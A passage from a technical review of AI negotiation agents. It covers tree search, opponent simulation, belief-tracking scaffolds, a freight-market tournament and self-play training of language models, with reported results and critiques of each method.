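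Lewis and colleagues' method spends as many rollouts on a hopeless candidate as on a good one. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, concentrates on the promising ones. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps, which Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, describe as follows:

1. Selection: follow promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree.
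2. Expansion: add a new move there.
3. Simulation: play on from that move to the end of the game.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the score of every move along the path.

Simulation with language models takes a lot of compute, and *GLIDE* (2026) notes that some systems replace it with a learned estimate of how good the position is.

The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, use a rule that picks the move with the highest value of

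average result + c × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the agent from the opening example has run ten simulations. Six opened at 8 and averaged 7.7 points, three opened at 7 and averaged 7, and one opened at 9 and ended in a deal worth 7. With c = 2, the moves score about 8.6, 8.6 and 10.2, so the next simulation opens at 9 again, because one trial is too few to judge it.

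Buron and colleagues explain why the form of this method that works well in Go does not suit negotiation. In Go, a single score describes a position for both players, because whatever helps Black hurts White equally. The program can therefore choose White's moves by finding those worst for Black. In a mixed-motive negotiation, a program using the same rule would simulate an opponent who turns down good deals just to harm the agent, so Buron and colleagues' program keeps a separate score for each party.

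A negotiator also doesn't know what each deal is worth to the other side, whereas Go players see the same board. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to guess the opponent's item values in *Deal or No Deal*, so that the search could draw possible values from its guesses. The network guesses each item type separately, so a draw can break the rule that the pool is worth 10 points. In the example pool of one book, two hats and three balls, values of 4, 1 and 2 would make the pool worth 12 points. The program then switches to the nearest allowed set, in this case 4, 0 and 2, which are player B's actual values.

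A negotiator can choose from countless sentences and prices, far more than the 361 points on a Go board. The standard search tries every possible move once before looking deeper, so with endless moves it never looks more than one move ahead. Buron and colleagues instead add offers to the search gradually, so their program considers about 10 opening offers in its first 100 simulations and about 200 in 50,000. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) limits the search to which party to approach next and calculates the best offer to that party separately.

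Buron and colleagues tested their program on a ten-issue negotiation with ten billion possible deals, giving it about three minutes per offer. It beat an agent that made random offers and one that matched its opponent's concessions. Against a more sophisticated matching agent, the talks never ended, which the researchers call a draw, though it would be a failure for the owner of either agent. The search program did not make a large enough concession, and its opponent had overestimated what it could expect from a fair deal. With no deadline and no penalty for delay, neither had a reason to give way.

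### Language models inside the search

A language model can shrink the search tree by suggesting a few sensible moves. Shea and Yu did this in LGM-Zero, a search method for the seller in a business-school exercise about a used car. The seller will accept no less than $12,500, and the buyer will pay no more than $13,500. At each position, the search considers only five offers, which GPT-3.5 proposes. A network trained through self-play estimates the value of each position, so the program needs no rollouts. The seller guesses the size of the surplus from the offers so far, then searches as if that guess were certain.

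The search targets an equal split, at $13,000, rather than the highest price. In 100 simulated sales to GPT-4, the gap between the two sides' gains averaged 12% of the surplus, compared with 36% when the seller used the same framework without LGM-Zero and 57% when GPT-4 played the seller unaided. With 30 people as buyers, the gap was 30% for the search agent and 61% for GPT-4, after Shea and Yu removed conversations in which their software misread a price. The search agent also sold for more, averaging $13,032 compared with $12,702. The models are now several generations old, but the results show that a search can steer toward a fair deal as well as a profitable one.

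Shea and Yu limited the agent to ten searches per move because people were waiting for its replies. Ten searches cover at most 50 positions, so the outcome depended heavily on the value network. The agent also has an obvious weakness on its last turn, when it asks for just $100 above its limit or accepts any better offer. A buyer who knew this could wait and pay $12,600.

Searching at every turn is slow. *RoT* (Hui and Tu, 2024) tried to save the lessons from past searches as written advice. Its agent sold second-hand goods and searched using rollouts in which one model played both seller and buyer. GPT-4 then studied the points in past search trees where the choice of move had mattered most, and wrote guidelines for later negotiations. In the table, −1 is the buyer's ideal price, 1 is the seller's, and failed negotiations count as 0.

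| Seller | Unaided | With search | With guidelines only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.64 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Search helped all three sellers, but the guidelines alone helped two of them about as much and ChatGPT much more. Hui and Tu think that the models had been too accommodating and that the guidelines led them to defend the item's value before lowering the price. If so, a few sentences of advice can replace much of the search when a model's main fault is simple.

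These results come from only 18 negotiations per condition, or nine with GPT-4 as the seller. The scale also favours sellers that refuse deals, since one that refused every offer would score zero and beat all three unaided models. GPT-4 with both aids reached a deal in only 56% of its negotiations. When the researchers made the search penalise failed negotiations, GPT-4 reached a deal every time and scored 0.59.

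*A Dual-Mind Framework for Strategic and Expressive Negotiation Agent* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the results of tree searches so that it can reply without searching. The researchers ran the searches in advance and paired the best move at each turn with moves the search had rejected. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer the better move in each pair. Several critics, played by GPT-3.5, check each draft reply for faults such as rudeness or repetition, and the model rewrites the draft if most of them reject it.

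As a buyer facing simulated sellers, this agent reached a deal in 84% of its negotiations, compared with 44% for GDP-Zero, an earlier system that searches at every turn. Search was only part of the reason. The trained model without the critics reached a deal in 40%, and Llama with the critics but without the training did so in 42%. Most of the improvement came from closing more deals, since the buyer's benefit per deal changed much less. Dividing the study's measure of that benefit by the deal rate gives about 0.64 per deal for the full agent, 0.60 without the training and 0.58 without the critics.

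### Imitating a particular opponent

All these agents simulate a fairly generic partner. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the simulated partner on the real one's past behaviour, in games where the same two agents meet repeatedly. Simply giving a model the record of past talks had little effect. When two Gemini 2.5 Flash models bargained over a price 20 times, their results mostly stayed the same.

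The method adapts smooth fictitious play, a randomised version of the fictitious play that Garrido-Merchán ran on matching pennies. If the opponent made move b in k of the previous t − 1 rounds, the player assumes that its probability is k / (t − 1). The smooth version then picks the move a with the highest value of

expected reward of a + ηₜ × random noise

where ηₜ (eta) shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. If a partner had accepted 8 in four of ten earlier talks, the agent in the opening example would put the chance at 40% and usually ask for 7. The noise would occasionally make it try something else, which makes it harder to exploit.

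This rule guarantees that, over T rounds, the player's expected total shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows no faster than √T. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero, even if the opponent keeps changing. However, the comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores the possibility that tougher early play would have taught the opponent to concede.

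Counting past moves is useless in conversation because people and models rarely repeat a sentence exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the counts with a language model:

1. An auxiliary model reads the rules and the transcripts of all earlier talks, summarises how the opponent behaves, and then plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent brainstorms five strategies and writes a message for each.
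3. For each message, the agent's ordinary model and the auxiliary model play out the rest of the talks.
4. The agent sends the message that earned the highest simulated reward, waits for the real reply and repeats the process.

The auxiliary model has instructions to assume the best outcome for the agent when the outcome is uncertain. This makes sense with a regular partner, since the agent still learns something from an ambitious offer that fails, but in a one-off sale such an offer could lose the deal.

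### Gains and costs

The researchers tested the method on two games with up to ten turns per negotiation. In one, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 haggle over a price. In the other, two players each hold 25 units of a resource they value at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of one they value at 2.5, with the two resources reversed between the players. If they swapped their 25 units, each would gain 50 in value.

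The table shows how much each method changed the average reward in the price game, compared with the same model's ordinary play. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had a memory of earlier negotiations.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | Claude Sonnet 4, seller | Qwen3, buyer | Qwen3, seller | Llama 3.3, buyer | Llama 3.3, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | +11.2 | n/a | n/a |
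| Five candidates, a judge picks | +0.7 | +2.1 | +4.1 | +18.1 | −1.8 | +10.6 |
| All simulations inside one reply | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +11.1 | +0.3 | +5.3 |
| Opponent simulation, no brainstorming | −1.2 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +11.6 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Opponent simulation, full method | +3.0 | +2.8 | +10.0 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +14.7 |

The researchers don't specify whether these figures are units of money or percentages of the surplus, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the sizes of the gains. The full method had the highest average in every column, although its lead was sometimes tiny. When Qwen was the seller, letting a judge pick from five candidates worked almost as well as simulating them.

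Brainstorming different strategies mattered a great deal, because even an accurate simulation is little help if all five candidates are much the same. Without brainstorming, opponent simulation did worse than the judge in four of the six columns, and Llama's gain as a seller disappeared.

In the exchange game, the full method had the highest average in five of six cases. Longer reasoning was sometimes nearly as good. When Claude moved first, longer reasoning raised its reward by 27 and the full method raised it by 31. The two players' combined value was highest when both used opponent simulation, so the method also helped them find better trades. In the price game, the method still worked when the opponent's limit changed every time, so the agent had learned more than a single price.

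With four candidates, the method used between 5.5 and 13 times as many tokens as ordinary play, depending on the model. For Gemini, four candidates raised token use from about 25,000 to 278,000 and the reward by 12.1. Ten candidates used about two and a half times as many tokens as four and raised the reward by 12.7, which is no real improvement given the margins of error. The simulations can run in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow as fast as token use.

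### When the simulated opponent is a copy of the agent

In most of these tests, the auxiliary model was the same model as the agent. In mirror-play, the real opponent behaves the same way, which makes search look better than it would against an unfamiliar opponent. To avoid this "self-modeling bias", Liu and colleagues had the smaller Flash-Lite imitate the opponent when both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

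The method did transfer to other models. Gemini agents that used their own model to imitate Claude, Qwen or Llama gained 5.4 to 6.9 as buyers and 4.1 to 5.2 as sellers. The transcripts probably made this possible, since as more talks accumulated, the simulation got better at picking the candidate that would do best against the real opponent. In a first meeting there are no transcripts, so the simulation has to rely on the model's own habits.

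Small errors in the imitation can add up. Suppose its probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points at each of five opponent turns. On a scale where the best possible reward is 1, Liu and colleagues show that the simulated value of a strategy can then be wrong by up to 0.25. The loss from choosing the wrong strategy can be twice as large, because one estimate may be too low and another too high. If a partner would accept offer A 50% of the time and an equally valuable offer B 30% of the time, an imitation that puts both at 40% cannot separate them. Each estimate is off by 10 points, but choosing B costs 20. (The paper's theorem gives only half this bound on the loss, which this example contradicts.)

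People are the hardest opponents to simulate, and Liu and colleagues did not test any. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that behavioural models designed for people do not fully capture how language models play. In bargaining, an agent that simulated people with GPT-5-mini might expect them to accept low offers as readily as that model did in *SocialGym*. If the agent then made such offers, people might walk out, as some did in Lewis and colleagues' experiment.

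Checking whether the simulation predicts the next reply correctly is useful, but *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) points out that a correct prediction does not prove that a model is tracking an opponent whose behaviour changes. An agent that averages over all past talks may also be slow to notice a change. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes an agent for repeated games that instead picks one likely opponent strategy from a list each round, giving more weight to recent behaviour if it detects a shift. It then tests its own strategies against the one it picked.

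An agent facing a stranger can also simulate several kinds of partner and weight the results by its belief state. In the opening example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether the other side has a 70% or a 40% chance of accepting 8. Opening at 8 is worth 7.40 if the chance is 70% and 6.79 if it is 40%, while opening at 7 is worth 6.95 in both cases. The agent should still open at 8 unless it is at least 74% sure that it faces the tougher partner.

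## Search and belief tracking compared across environments

A method that improves one agent's deals may do nothing for a stronger agent, or for the same agent in a different game. The reason is hard to find because researchers usually add several things at once, such as a record of past offers, a guess at the other side's priorities and a rule for making concessions, and any of these could be responsible for an improvement. Researchers also use the terms "planning" and "belief" loosely. Some "planning" modules write a plan without simulating how the talks would continue, and some "belief" modules keep notes instead of probabilities.

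### A tracker and a planner

The scaffold that Zhu and colleagues built for *PieArena* involves belief tracking and search only loosely. It adds two private steps before each message. In the state tracking step, the model lists both sides' offers, the best package the other side has proposed so far, and how much each issue seems to matter to that side, marking each priority as stated or hypothesized. In the strategic planning step, it sets a goal for the round, chooses tactics and drafts an offer.

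In one job negotiation, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus and then cut it to $25,000. The candidate's tracker still listed the $40,000 as part of the best package so far. The planner recommended asking for the $40,000 again, suggested splitting the payment to make approval easier, and set $35,000 as the minimum for that round. An unaided model could do the same by rereading the conversation, but the scaffold makes the model check earlier offers every time.

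The tracker rates priorities as high, medium or low, and the planner never simulates a reply, so neither step is belief tracking or search in the strict sense. Zhu and colleagues also tested the two modules separately, but we can't tell from the full scaffold's scores how much each one contributed.

The table shows how the full scaffold performed when copies of a model played *SnyderMed*, the six-term job negotiation. Scores are fractions of the largest possible joint gain, and failed talks count as zero in the last column.

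| Model | Score per completed deal | Deals out of 20 | Score over all 20 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 → 0.934 | 18 → 18 | 0.76 → 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 → 0.948 | 20 → 18 | 0.95 → 0.85 |

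The scaffold mostly helped models that had been missing good trades, as measured by completed deals. Six of the 13 models improved significantly, and none with the scaffold did significantly worse than the student pairs. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which had already beaten the students, hardly changed, partly because scores cannot exceed 1. GPT-5 could gain at most 0.040, so a harder case might show a benefit that this one could not.

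The scaffold also seems to have made agreement less likely. The 13 models closed 240 of 260 negotiations without it and 222 with it. If failed talks count as zero, the overall average goes from 0.79 to 0.78, so the lost deals offset the gains on completed ones. Opus 4.5 still does much better with the scaffold, while Grok 3, which improved most per deal, does worse. Some of the failures may be clerical, since both copies have to record identical terms. A company could probably prevent those with a confirmation step.

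### The same scaffold against rivals and students

In matches between different models, either both had the scaffold or neither did. Shares average 50% either way, so these matches show which models gained on the others but not whether an agent with the scaffold beats one without it. In the multi-issue cases, the share of the value won by Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rose from 42% without the scaffold to 53% with it, moving the model from twelfth place to seventh. Opus 4.5's share fell from 59% to 51%. The scaffold had helped Opus create value in self-play, but it may have helped rivals more by giving them abilities that Opus already had.

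The property sale against students was the only environment where just one side had the scaffold and its result was compared with an unaided agent's. GPT-5 took 58.1% of the surplus without the scaffold and 62.4% with it, with 34 completed sales in each condition. The difference is not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real gain of four points.

The scaffold also made some models worse at arithmetic. At the end of each multi-issue deal, the models had to report what the deal was worth to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right 80.0% of the time without the scaffold and 56.8% with it, and Grok 3 mini fell from 80.6% to 62.5%. GPT-5.2 was always right either way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes and plans overload the weaker models, which already have long instructions and scoring rules to follow.

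These errors did not obviously lower the models' shares. Grok 3 mini's share rose from 45% to 53% even as its arithmetic got worse, and across all the multi-issue deals, accuracy had no detectable relationship with share. Accepting a deal worse than walking away is more serious, and GPT-4.1 did this more often with the scaffold. Without it, 96.8% of its multi-issue deals were at least as good as walking away, compared with 89.6% with it. A calculator and an automatic check against the walk-away value would be sensible additions to any scaffold for a weaker model.

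### Computed offers and borrowed rules

Another approach is to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that estimates the other side's preferences and passes them to a linear-programming solver, which finds the best offer within given constraints. The agent then chooses among the resulting offers, considering how likely the partner is to accept each one.

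The campsite game shows what a solver can add. Suppose the agent values each package of food at 5 points, water at 4 and firewood at 3, and estimates the other camper's values as 3, 5 and 4. There are three packages of each, and the agent thinks the other camper will insist on at least 18 points. An obvious offer is all the water and one package of firewood, which gives the other camper 19 points and leaves the agent 21. A solver would find a better offer, two packages of water and two of firewood, which gives the other camper exactly 18 and leaves the agent 22. But if the estimated values or the 18-point minimum are wrong, the solver can make a bad offer even though its calculations are correct.

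*ASTRA* averaged 24.31 points in completed deals, compared with 20.75 for a baseline agent. But 16% of its talks ended with someone walking away, compared with 4% for the baseline. When those talks are included, the averages are 21.22 and 20.12, so most of the apparent advantage came from excluding failed talks, which *ASTRA*'s tougher offers had made more likely. The score depends on the estimates, the solver and the final choice of offer, so it cannot be credited to belief tracking alone.

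*GENEGO* combines three remedies for common failures of prompted agents. A ledger records every offer the agent has made or agreed to, so that the agent doesn't contradict itself. A partner model compares items in pairs, estimates which one the other side prefers, and combines the results into a ranking of their priorities. A tit-for-tat rule ties the agent's concessions to the other side's and keeps the agent above its walk-away threshold. The agent averaged 22.0 points in a multi-issue game, compared with 19.1 for a strong agent that relied on its prompt alone.

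The partner model found the exact order of priorities on 82% of turns and the top priority on 97%. Its accuracy rose with its confidence, from 14% at the lowest confidence to 94% at the highest. The student model in BOND, by contrast, was badly overconfident. But accurate beliefs don't explain the 2.9-point gain by themselves. The ledger and the concession rule changed at the same time, and either could have raised the score even with a poor estimate of what the partner wanted.

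Kitashima, Higa and Fujita (2026) show more clearly, in *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation (Student Abstract)*, how much a concession rule can do without any beliefs. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a software tool with five standard strategies. Three concede over time at different speeds, and two respond to the opponent's recent concessions. The model had to consult the tool at least once per turn but could choose the strategy and make the final decision. It bargained against nine programmed opponents over six issues, with 15,625 possible deals.

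The tool raised o4-mini's average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.542 to 0.628, or about 16%. More than three quarters of the gain came from three opponents. Against one of them, AgentGG, the score rose from 0.376 to 0.628, while against a program that conceded at a steady rate it rose only from 0.623 to 0.628. Kitashima and colleagues found that the tool made the length of the negotiations less erratic, and they credit it with preventing the model from conceding too early or holding out pointlessly.

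The tool neither estimates preferences nor looks ahead, so this gain cannot be attributed to belief tracking or search. In studies that combine a concession rule with other components, the rule alone may improve results considerably. A capable model still had to choose well among the strategies. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.422 with the same tool, well below o4-mini without it. The study did not report how any of the five strategies would have performed on its own, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

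### Nine programs in a freight market

All of these tests involve two parties and a single deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reports a tournament in which agents also had to compete for trading partners. Its authors work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation.

Nine programs each play both a shipper, which needs goods moved, and a carrier, which moves them. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, over price alone, with six turns per side. Neither side can take back a concession, and an illegal offer ends that negotiation. If the reference price for a route is $2,000, carriers can ask between $1,850 and $2,150. A shipper whose goods cost $2,000 and sell for $5,000 can pay up to $3,000, so there is usually plenty of room for a deal.

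After the negotiations, a matching procedure pairs each shipper with at most one carrier. Shippers prefer the carriers that agreed to the lowest prices, and carriers prefer the shippers that agreed to the highest. The result is stable, meaning that no shipper and carrier would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Unmatched shippers and carriers earn nothing. A carrier can therefore negotiate a high price with every shipper and still get no work, because every shipper found a cheaper carrier.

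The researchers ran the balanced market 400 times with all nine programs on each side. They then made carriers scarce by removing two, rotating through all 36 possible pairs over 432 runs, and did the same for shippers. The table shows each carrier's average margin above the reference price, with unmatched carriers counted as zero.

| Program | How it sets its price | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce | Matched when shippers are scarce |
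|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Imitates OPT2's offers, with a learned rule for accepting | $99 | $112 | $65 | 62% |
| RL | Reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations | $90 | $142 | $41 | 16% |
| OPT2 | Fits a trend to the other side's offers and computes the best price | $84 | $114 | $64 | 69% |
| OPT | Computes the best price from the other side's latest offer | $80 | $79 | $75 | 76% |
| IS | Tests seven offers against 24 guesses at the other side's limit | $71 | $115 | $31 | 23% |
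| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers only | $46 | $61 | $60 | 86% |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning with rival carriers or shippers | $29 | $36 | $36 | 92% |
| RV | Follows R's schedule but weighs closing now against continuing | −$22 | $0 | −$40 | 89% |
| R | Follows a fixed schedule of concessions | −$46 | −$19 | −$62 | 94% |

The top four programs in the balanced market were statistically tied. Three of them either estimate what the other side will accept or imitate a program that does, and the fourth, RL, was trained against such programs. R and RV came last in all three markets. They found work easily, but often by charging less than the reference price.

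RL and IS made the opposite mistake. RL beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it found work only 16% of the time. It had trained on one negotiation at a time, and IS calculates its offers with no model of rival carriers, so neither allowed for being undercut. ML2, OPT and OPT2 balanced price and the chance of a match better. They don't model rivals either, so they might have failed in the same way with other settings.

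RL2, which had trained against rivals, kept finding matches, but on poor terms. As a shipper, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and carriers accepted immediately. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the poor terms to an input describing the program's other negotiations, because that input stayed constant during training. It also stayed constant in deployment, so it can explain at most why RL2 never learned to adapt to its other negotiations.

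RL2's overpaying probably also distorted the carriers' results. When shippers were scarce, RL earned about 20% above the reference price on the few jobs it got. Carriers cannot ask for more than 7.5% above that price, so the rest must have come from shippers that offered too much. Without RL2 among the shippers, the carriers' margins would probably be lower and their ranking might change.

Shippers gained almost nothing from being more sophisticated. In the balanced market, eight of the nine averaged between $1,039 and $1,125, with no significant differences among them, and the simple program R came second. The ninth, RL2, averaged only $788. When carriers were scarce, no shipper did significantly better than any other.

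The tournament does not test belief tracking and search separately. Comparing OPT with OPT2 comes closest to testing belief tracking, because OPT2 uses the whole history of offers while OPT uses only the latest one. OPT2 averaged more than OPT when carriers were scarce and less when shippers were scarce, but it also varies its offers at random, so these differences may not come from its use of the history. The "search" program, IS, guesses hidden limits using a technique from a tree-search method but never builds a tree.

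### Language models in the same market

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, against R, OPT2 and ML2. Each model played 40 negotiation days in each role. The models lost significantly to OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Against R they had four significant wins and ten losses, but two of the wins went to models that often failed to close a deal and so scored zero while R lost money.

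The best of them, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, averaged $1,264 as a shipper. This was more than any of the three programs, but the difference was not significant. As a carrier it made $25, compared with $64 for OPT2 and $69 for ML2. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model found a match in only 2.5% of cases because nearly all its replies hit the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU workstation.

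These results provide little evidence about current frontier models. The language models tested were small or old, and each had only one prompt. The programs also had information about their other negotiations, whereas the models' prompts gave them their price limits and the history of a single negotiation. Still, for a company that wants a cheap agent to negotiate freight prices, a small program that computes its offers looks like a better choice than a small language model.

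### Where the additions help

The clearest pattern is that added structure helps most when the base model understands the game but misses trades or concedes erratically, as Opus 4.5 and o4-mini do. A model that already finds nearly all the value has little room to improve, and a weaker one may misuse the extra material, as GPT-4.1 did when it accepted more losing deals. The language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help.

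The number of issues matters less consistently. Agents can miss more trades when there are more issues, and *PieArena*'s scaffold had its clearest effects in multi-issue cases. But Liu and colleagues' opponent simulation also improved results when price was the only issue. Even in the ten-term car sale, Cosentino and colleagues' template for exchanging concessions left the combined score almost unchanged, although they cite earlier work in which structured workflows improved play in *Deal or No Deal*. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues point to MiCRO, a strategy with no opponent model or learning, which beat the strongest entrants from four years of the main automated-negotiation competition because the competition's standard games did not reward more sophisticated strategies.

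Whether an addition to an agent appears to work can depend on the opponent. Kitashima and colleagues would have found only a small gain without three of their nine opponents, and Buron and colleagues' tree search also did well against some opponents and badly against others. In a market, the agent also has to beat the rivals on its own side.

Few comparisons test search or belief tracking on its own. Konishi and colleagues' test of preference estimates comes closest for belief tracking, and Lewis and colleagues' test of rollouts comes closest for search. The table lists these alongside comparisons that add several components at once.

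| Environment | Addition | Base model | Effect | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-term job offer, own copy | State tracker and planner | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 per deal | The whole scaffold |
| Six-term job offer, own copy | State tracker and planner | GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 per deal, not significant | The whole scaffold |
| Property price, students | State tracker and planner | GPT-5 | 58% → 62% of the surplus, not significant | The whole scaffold |
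| Multi-issue bargaining | Preference estimates and a solver | GPT-4o | 20.12 → 21.22 points over all talks | The whole package |
| Multi-issue bargaining | Ledger, preference estimates and tit-for-tat | A prompted language model | 19.1 → 22.0 points | The whole package |
| Six issues, programmed opponents | Standard concession strategies | o4-mini | 0.542 → 0.628 | Neither beliefs nor search |
| Six parties, five issues | Preference estimates | GPT-4.1 | 37% → 62% full agreement | Belief tracking |
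| *Deal or No Deal*, people | Rollouts | Small network from 2017 | 4.7 → 5.2 points | Search |

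## Whether the results carry over to cooperative and mixed-motive games

Most of the training experiments tested a model on the game it had practised. An agent that has learned to haggle over the price of a car may later have to play a different game, such as poker, or negotiate under different payoffs, for instance if the buyer and seller now work for the same company. It may also meet an unfamiliar partner, or another party may join the talks, such as a bank that has to approve the loan. Coping with one of these changes is weak evidence of coping with the others. A model that adapts well to a new card game may still be easy to exploit, and one that works well with a stranger may fail in a group of five.

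### Shared interests in 2024

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, varied the payoffs. In their example, two hungry people sharing a pizza have opposed interests in the slices, but if both love cheese, they want the same amount on top and only need to find this out. When a negotiation included a shared interest, or issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, both players could earn more than half of the maximum payoff. The models of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, did worst in these cooperative games.

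The models also struggled to reach valid agreements, which required both players' private notes to match on the terms. GPT-4 did so in 28% of self-play games, compared with 61% for Claude 2. Meta's LLaMA 2 models reached no agreements in ten attempts at the simplest game.

Newer models do much better in other games, where copies of GPT-5 and of GPT-6 Sol captured nearly all of the possible joint gain. Neither result comes from a repeat of the 2024 test, so it is unclear whether models still have more trouble when their interests are shared than when they are opposed.

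### Zero-sum practice and better mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models through self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a negotiation over five resources such as wheat and wood. In the negotiation, as in the trading game in *Breaking the Impasse*, a trade can benefit both players, but the reward goes only to whoever finishes ahead.

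One model plays both sides. After each game, the training algorithm gives each side credit of

R − b

where R is its reward and b is a running average of past rewards for that game and role. Without these averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with some in science and general knowledge. The training games contained none of this material. The table also shows how often each model won the resource negotiation against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

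| Training of a 4B Qwen3 model | Average on eight reasoning tests | Negotiations won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 15.6% |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-play, noughts and crosses | 41.3% | 30.5% |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker | 43.4% | 28.7% |
| Self-play, negotiation | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5% | 33.2% |

Reasoning scores rose by about ten points, a substantial gain. Imitating more than twice as many games brought no further improvement, so self-play provided a benefit beyond imitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did slightly better, with an average of 46.0%, and following it with self-play on the games raised the average to 48.1%.

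Better reasoning did not go with better bargaining. Of the models trained through self-play, the one that practised only negotiation won the most negotiations but improved least in reasoning. Noughts and crosses involves no bargaining, yet training on it alone nearly doubled the share of negotiations won. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to follow rules and make valid moves, as it did for Liao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 model. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 46.2%, more than any model in the table. (A separate log of training progress puts the three-game model at 56%, apparently from very few games.)

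The negotiating skill carried over to a larger version of the same game. With eight resources instead of five, the three-game model still won 31.0% of negotiations, while the imitation model dropped to 8.7%. But the larger game was also zero-sum, and neither the negotiation results nor the reasoning scores measure cooperation. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work.

### Rewarding reasoning that sounds general

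A model can win at poker with a rule about kings and queens that is useless anywhere else. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to discourage this by training on the same three games with a different credit formula:

credit = (R − b) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 scores the model's reasoning on both new terms. φ (phi) ranges from 0, for reasoning tied to the game, to 1, for general methods such as listing cases and calculating expected values. ψ (psi) ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game.

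Suppose a win is worth 0.4 before the adjustment and ψ is zero. The model gets the full 0.4 if its reasoning was general and nothing if it was game-specific. But if a loss is worth −1.6, the model takes the full penalty for general reasoning and none for game-specific reasoning. Multiplying by φ therefore encourages general methods only in games that turned out better than usual.

The trained model solved 20% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 10%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more correct answers. Its score on a programming test rose by about ten points. On another competition, the model scored 60%, compared with 45% when Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL themselves. But Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6% for their own model, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, so it is doubtful that the new formula is better.

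The researchers also tested three unfamiliar games. In Snake, the win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for SPIRAL. In a game of questioning and deception, it was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for SPIRAL. With only ten matches per game, these differences could easily be due to chance. None of the tests involved a shared reward.

### Adding a cooperative game

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) included a cooperative game in both training and testing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, then tested it on a harder game of each kind: Connect Four, the larger poker game Leduc Hold'em, and a bigger version of Hanabi. They used a form of GRPO that credits each turn with the rewards that follow it and compares each player only with others in the same role.

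The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% on the bigger Hanabi. A model trained only on noughts and crosses also got better at Hanabi. It scored 29.8 on a normalised scale in the bigger version, close to the 33.9 of the model trained on small Hanabi. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a skill learned in a zero-sum game can help in a cooperative one.

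The skill may be fairly basic, since training heavily penalised invalid moves and part of the improvement could come from following the rules. The researchers also scored Hanabi only between copies of the same model, so the scores would not show whether the models relied on private conventions, as earlier Hanabi agents did. The Hanabi-trained models could have developed such conventions, but the noughts-and-crosses model had no chance to because it never trained on Hanabi.

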